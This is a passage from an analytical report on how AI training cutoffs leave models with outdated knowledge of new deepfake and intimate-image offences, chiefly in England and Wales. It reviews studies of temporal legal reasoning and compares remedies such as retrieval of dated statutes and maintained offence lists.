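Other writers confuse enactment with commencement. A post by VerifyMy (2026), which sells age-checking technology, called Royal Assent "a formality that will bring the legislation into force". Royal Assent brought little of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* into force, because ministers choose the start dates for most of it. Kingsley Napley gave 29 June as the date for the whole Act, but only part of it started that day. Stuart Miller Solicitors list the offence concerning strangulation pornography as in force from 29 June, which is 130 days too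 early. The law firm DWF was more careful, telling police forces in an article published on 3 July that the Act was not fully in force and warning them about officers acting on "anticipated powers".

In *Sharing Images Without Consent (UK)*, McNamara says that creating an explicit deepfake is an offence under the Online Safety Act 2023. That Act introduced the sharing offences, but the creation offence comes from section 138 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, as the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* confirm. McNamara cites the right Act further down the page, but an AI whose search tool retrieves only the earlier passage would miss the correction. It could then date the creation offence to January 2024, when the sharing offences began, and wrongly tell a man that he committed a crime by making a deepfake in 2025.

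An article on Mondaq lists only an unlimited fine as the penalty for the creation offence, although the maximum sentence includes six months in prison. The mistake may come from an earlier stage of the debate, when ministers wanted only a fine. The article also calls the picture a "purported sexual image", where the statute says "intimate".

Nobody appears to have shown that a model repeats these particular errors, but they are more likely to matter for a new offence because there are fewer correct pages to outweigh them.

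### Two training cutoffs and three years of changes

*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) reports that two deployed models, ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, were trained on data from before 1 November 2024. The table compares that date with the main legal changes since January 2024.

| Date | Change | Before 1 November 2024? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2024 | England and Wales: sharing an intimate deepfake | Yes |
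| 3 September 2024 | Australia (federal): transmitting one | Yes |
| 10 October 2024 | South Korea: Cabinet approves the ban on possessing and viewing them | Yes, by three weeks |
| 19 May 2025 | United States (federal): publishing one | No |
| September 2025 | Texas: producing a still image, as well as a video | No |
| October 2025 | Florida: generating one | No |
| 3 November 2025 | South Australia: making one | No |
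| 1 January 2026 | Czech Republic: misusing someone's identity to make pornography | No |
| 6 February 2026 | England and Wales: creating or requesting one | No |
| 16 February 2026 | New South Wales: making one | No |
| 19 May 2026 | United States (federal): platforms must remove reported images | No |
| 29 June 2026 | England and Wales: making or supplying a generator | No |
| 6 November 2026 | England and Wales: possessing or publishing three kinds of pornography | No |
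| 2 December 2026 | European Union: ban on nudification systems | No |

Eleven of the fourteen changes came too late to be in either model's training data. Without outside sources, both models would lack the main American offence and the English creation offence. Their training data may instead include the UK government's proposal of April 2024, which would have required a harmful motive and never became law. A user who asked about creating sexual deepfakes could therefore get a confident description of an offence that does not exist.

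Both companies have since released newer models, presumably with later cutoffs. But a model with a cutoff of 1 January 2026 would still miss the last six changes. It could also have learned that Parliament had enacted the creation offence but that ministers had not yet brought it into force, which stopped being true five weeks after the cutoff.

### The pornography offences of November 2026

The Ministry of Justice's guidance on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* sets out the offences that began in England and Wales on 6 November. Possessing or publishing pornography is now a crime if it explicitly and realistically shows any of the following:

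- someone being strangled or suffocated
- penetrative sex between close relatives, or people who seem to be relatives or to be pretending to be, including some step and foster relationships if one of them is, or pretends to be, under 18
- sexual activity between at least two people, if at least one appears to be under 16 or to be pretending to be

The people in the image must look real to a reasonable person, so a realistic AI-generated film can qualify but an obvious cartoon cannot. In December 2025, a minister told the House of Lords that acted or posed strangulation could qualify if it was explicit and realistic, according to Parallel Parliament's record of the debate.

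Possession carries up to two years in prison for the first two categories and up to three for the third. Publishing carries up to five years for all three. Publishing includes making an image available to even one other person by any means.

A person may have a defence if they had a legitimate reason for having or publishing the image, or if they had not seen it and had no cause to suspect what it was. Someone charged with possession can also argue that they received the image without asking for it and didn't keep it for an unreasonable time. Another defence covers people who took part in the act shown. According to PCB Byrne, the act must not have involved non-consensual harm, and a participant may publish the image only to the other participants. This defence is unlikely to help with a wholly generated image, because nobody took part in the act it shows.

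These offences differ from the creation offence in two ways that matter to an AI: they cover images that don't resemble any identifiable person, and possession alone is enough to commit them.

Suppose a man in Norwich keeps realistic AI-generated clips of invented adults in a cloud account, and some depict strangulation. When these offences took effect on 6 November, he began committing one without doing anything new, because possession is a continuing act. If he asks an AI agent a week later to copy the clips to a new account, the agent would be helping him to possess them. If he asks it to post them, the agent would carry out the more serious offence. An agent that knows only the older law might see no legal reason to refuse, because the clips show adults and no real person.

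If the man had asked on 1 November whether he could keep his collection, a simple "yes" would have been bad advice, because he had five days left to delete the clips that were about to become illegal. The ministry had published its guidance only on 16 October, three weeks before the offences began. An AI that advises people therefore needs to know which laws are about to take effect, even if it obeys only the law in force.

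Where an offence applies can be as confusing as when it takes effect. The minister told the Lords that the ban on strangulation pornography would extend across the United Kingdom, but the ministry's guidance covers only England and Wales. A model with access only to the debate might give a user in Glasgow the English start date without checking whether it applies in Scotland.

### What the experiments show

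The experiments found so far test whether models can identify the version of a law that applies on a given date. None was designed to test deepfake offences.

Prior and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to write questions about changes to six German statutes, in areas such as civil law, tax and criminal procedure. Two senior law students and a qualified lawyer accepted 312 of the 697 questions. Of these, 115 depended on changes made after 1 November 2024. In one, a tenant objects by email in February 2025 to the termination of his lease. His objection is valid because email had been allowed since January, but it would have failed under the old rule, which required a signed letter.

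The researchers asked ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 the 115 questions, giving them different sources of information. The models did best when a program took the date from the question and gave them only statutory text valid on that date. The researchers tried two ways of finding the relevant text, so some results in the table are ranges. The figures show how often the model got a perfect score for the legal outcome and for using the right version of the law.

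| Sources available | ChatGPT-5.1, outcome | ChatGPT-5.1, version | Claude Sonnet 3.7, outcome | Claude Sonnet 3.7, version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 14% | 24% | 5% |
| Web search | 47% | 17% | 63% | 56% |
| Statutes valid on the date | 83% | 73–75% | 83–87% | 70–71% |

Many of the questions had only two plausible answers, so guessing would score about 50 per cent. Without sources, both models scored lower. This fits the finding that they mostly applied the old rule with confidence, since the questions were designed so that the old rule gave the wrong answer.

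The models had instructions to say when they had too little information. Claude did so 22 times and ChatGPT never did. Even without those 22 refusals, Claude would have been right only about 30 per cent of the time. Another AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, graded the answers. This could have introduced errors, but its scores closely matched a legal expert's on a sample of 192 answers.

Models also make the opposite mistake of applying a new law to old events. For *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. China's Civil Code had replaced several older statutes in 2021, but courts still had to apply those statutes to many earlier events. The researchers gave nine models the facts and the plaintiff's claims from samples of these cases and compared the provisions each model chose with those the court had cited.

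All nine models scored above 70 per cent when the new code applied and below 25 per cent when the older law did. But they scored at least 88 per cent when asked whether a provision belonged to the old law or the new one, and above 80 per cent on the rules for choosing between them. They had most of the relevant knowledge but didn't apply it to the facts, and giving them more time to reason rarely helped.

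The models favoured the new Chinese code even though the older statutes had been around for much longer, which complicates the idea that models are stuck with old law because there is more text about it. A plausible explanation is that old text causes errors mainly when a law changes near or after the cutoff, and that models favour the new law once the change is well known.

If the same happens with the English creation offence, models will first miss it and later apply it to acts from before it took effect. A chatbot might then wrongly tell a man who made a deepfake in January 2026 and never shared it that he had committed the offence.

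In *LexKairos*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the name of a Chinese statute and a date, and asked which version was in force. No model got more than 61 per cent of the 452 questions right. The best models scored about 93 per cent when they only had to say whether a particular version was in force on a particular date, though guessing would score about half on that task. This suggests that software should ask a model to check a specific version rather than recall the right one unaided.

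*CALRK-Bench* (2026), a set of tests on Korean law, cites a 2025 study called LawShift, in which models often failed to adjust their judgments after a statute changed.

These results probably apply to deepfake offences in broad terms, but not in detail. The German and Chinese tests mostly concern laws that replaced an earlier version. The English creation offence had no earlier version, so a model with outdated knowledge would more likely answer that no offence exists than apply an old rule. The German questions also did not draw on the country's criminal code, and Huang and colleagues used only civil judgments.

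### Where old knowledge causes harm

Outdated legal knowledge makes no difference to an image model whose developer bans all sexual images of real people, but other tasks depend more on the law itself.

Advice is probably the most common of these. If the woman in Cardiff believes that her colleague has done nothing illegal, she may never report him. A chatbot that knows about newer law can mislead her too. An article by Kingsley Napley described a power for courts to order offenders to delete intimate images, but on 25 August the government's online copy of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked that power as not in force. A chatbot that relied on the article could wrongly tell her that a court can already make such an order.

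A moderation system set up under the previous rules might also put a report of an intimate image in an ordinary queue and miss a new deadline. Since 29 June 2026, social networks and search services covered by the Online Safety Act have had to run systems designed to remove a reported intimate image, or hide it from search results, within 48 hours. A company can leave the image up if it considers that the image falls outside the definition, or that the report did not come from the person shown or someone acting for them.

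An agent that publishes files could have a similar problem. Suppose the owner of an adult website asks the agent to move his archive to a new server. The archive was lawful when he built it, and nobody in it is a victim of a deepfake. Some of the films may have become illegal on 6 November, and a developer's policy on intimate deepfakes would not cover them.

For coding agents, the risk depends on how much the developer's policy covers. An agent whose developer bans nudification tools should refuse to build one regardless of the date. An agent that refused only crimes, and whose knowledge ended in May 2026, could build the website for the programmer in Bristol without recognising that building it had become an offence.

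### Remedies and how they fail

Retraining a model on newer text gives it a later cutoff, but it still won't know about laws passed after that date. Retraining can also make the model worse at older law, which courts still apply to earlier conduct. And developers cannot update copies that people have already downloaded.

Instructions supplied at run time are quicker, because a developer can add a sentence about the creation offence to the text a model receives at the start of every conversation, and the change takes effect the same day. The Chinese experiment suggests such help has limits. When Huang and colleagues added hints about which law applies when, GPT-5.4's score on the older cases rose from 24 to 42 per cent at its high reasoning setting. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from at most 3 per cent to between 10 and 13 per cent with the milder hints.

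The instructions must also include the current date, or the model cannot determine whether 6 November has passed. Somebody also has to keep them up to date, because an instruction written in January 2026 that described private creation as still legal would have been wrong within weeks.

Retrieval, in which the system looks up the law before answering, has the best evidence behind it. But the German results depended on filtering the law by date, and accuracy fell substantially when the researchers removed the filter for a subset of questions. Ordinary web search was less reliable, and on questions about past law, it worked better for recent periods than for earlier ones. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites other research with similar results. In one study, searching a collection of only current law returned the wrong version of a provision. In another, outdated documents led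 models to abandon correct answers, although a clear statement of when the old information stopped applying helped larger models.

Each of the German questions included the date needed for filtering, but a worried user may write only that somebody has made a picture of her. The system should then ask when he made it, because the answer may be different for a picture made on 5 February 2026 and one made the next day.

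Official sources also lag behind the law. According to the government's legislation website, its revised texts "may not be fully up to date", and commencement orders not yet applied to the text may bring a provision labelled "prospective" into force. In July, the site marked the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* offence on child abuse image generators as prospective. An agent should also have checked for new regulations before saying that the offence was not yet in force.

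The first large group of provisions took effect on 29 June. The Home Office's *Circular 004/2026* (2026), which told the police and others about them, appeared at 4.24 that afternoon. TSO's *Daily List no. 126* (2026) shows that the printed regulations came out on 1 July, though the text may have been online earlier. These delays are short compared with a training cutoff more than a year old, and they matter most to an agent that acts on the day a new offence takes effect.

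A maintained list of offences could avoid some of this work. For each country it would record the forbidden acts, the start date and a link to the official text, and a lawyer could check every entry. But even a careful list oversimplifies. The section of the 2026 Act that changes the law on taking and copying intimate images came into force on 29 June only "for specified purposes", which a yes-or-no column can't express. A list can also miss a court ruling, such as the one in Wisconsin that protects possession of certain AI images at home. Every system that relies on the list will repeat any error in it.

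Refusing when in doubt works well for pictures, because a wrongly refused user loses little, but it works badly for advice. The woman in Cardiff needs to know whether to call the police, and a chatbot that won't discuss the subject doesn't help her. The rule also works only if the system recognises when its knowledge is doubtful. ChatGPT-5.1 answered all the German questions and got most of them wrong. Developers should make the check automatic for any question about whether something is a crime, rather than rely on the model to detect when one is needed.

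A sensible approach is to ban intimate deepfakes by policy, so that image generation doesn't depend on the law, and to use dated official texts for everything else. A chatbot giving legal advice should state the date its answer applies to. If it can't confirm that a provision is in force, it can still tell the user that the law has changed recently and that the police or a victims' charity can check.

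### General obedience or a fixed list

O'Keefe and colleagues prefer a general disposition to obey the law to a small set of hard-coded rules. They expect agents to keep up with legal changes themselves and to consult lawyers in hard cases. The history of the law on intimate deepfakes supports their objection to hard-coded rules. Rules that accurately reflected English law in January 2026 would have allowed people to create these deepfakes privately, and would have been wrong by 6 February.

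The experiments only partly support the rest of their position. Models did well when they were given the correct legal text for the relevant date. They did much worse when they had to choose their own sources, and they often failed to apply rules that they could state correctly. A disposition to obey the law does not solve this problem, because even a fully obedient agent that works from the law of 2024 will help its user commit a newer offence and report that the act is legal.

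A maintained list can avoid hard-coding what the system should do. An entry can give only the date the law changed and where to read the new text, leaving the agent to interpret the statute and apply it to the facts. This keeps most of the flexibility O'Keefe and colleagues want, and relieves the agent of the task that models have been worst at.

The official publisher of legislation would be a better keeper of the list than a private company. A company's mistakes and choices would shape what many AI systems refuse, which would invite a complaint similar to the one about developers imposing their own values. The official publisher already records commencement dates, and it could publish them in machine-readable form on the day ministers sign the regulations. For the English creation offence, that would have given developers 22 days to prepare.
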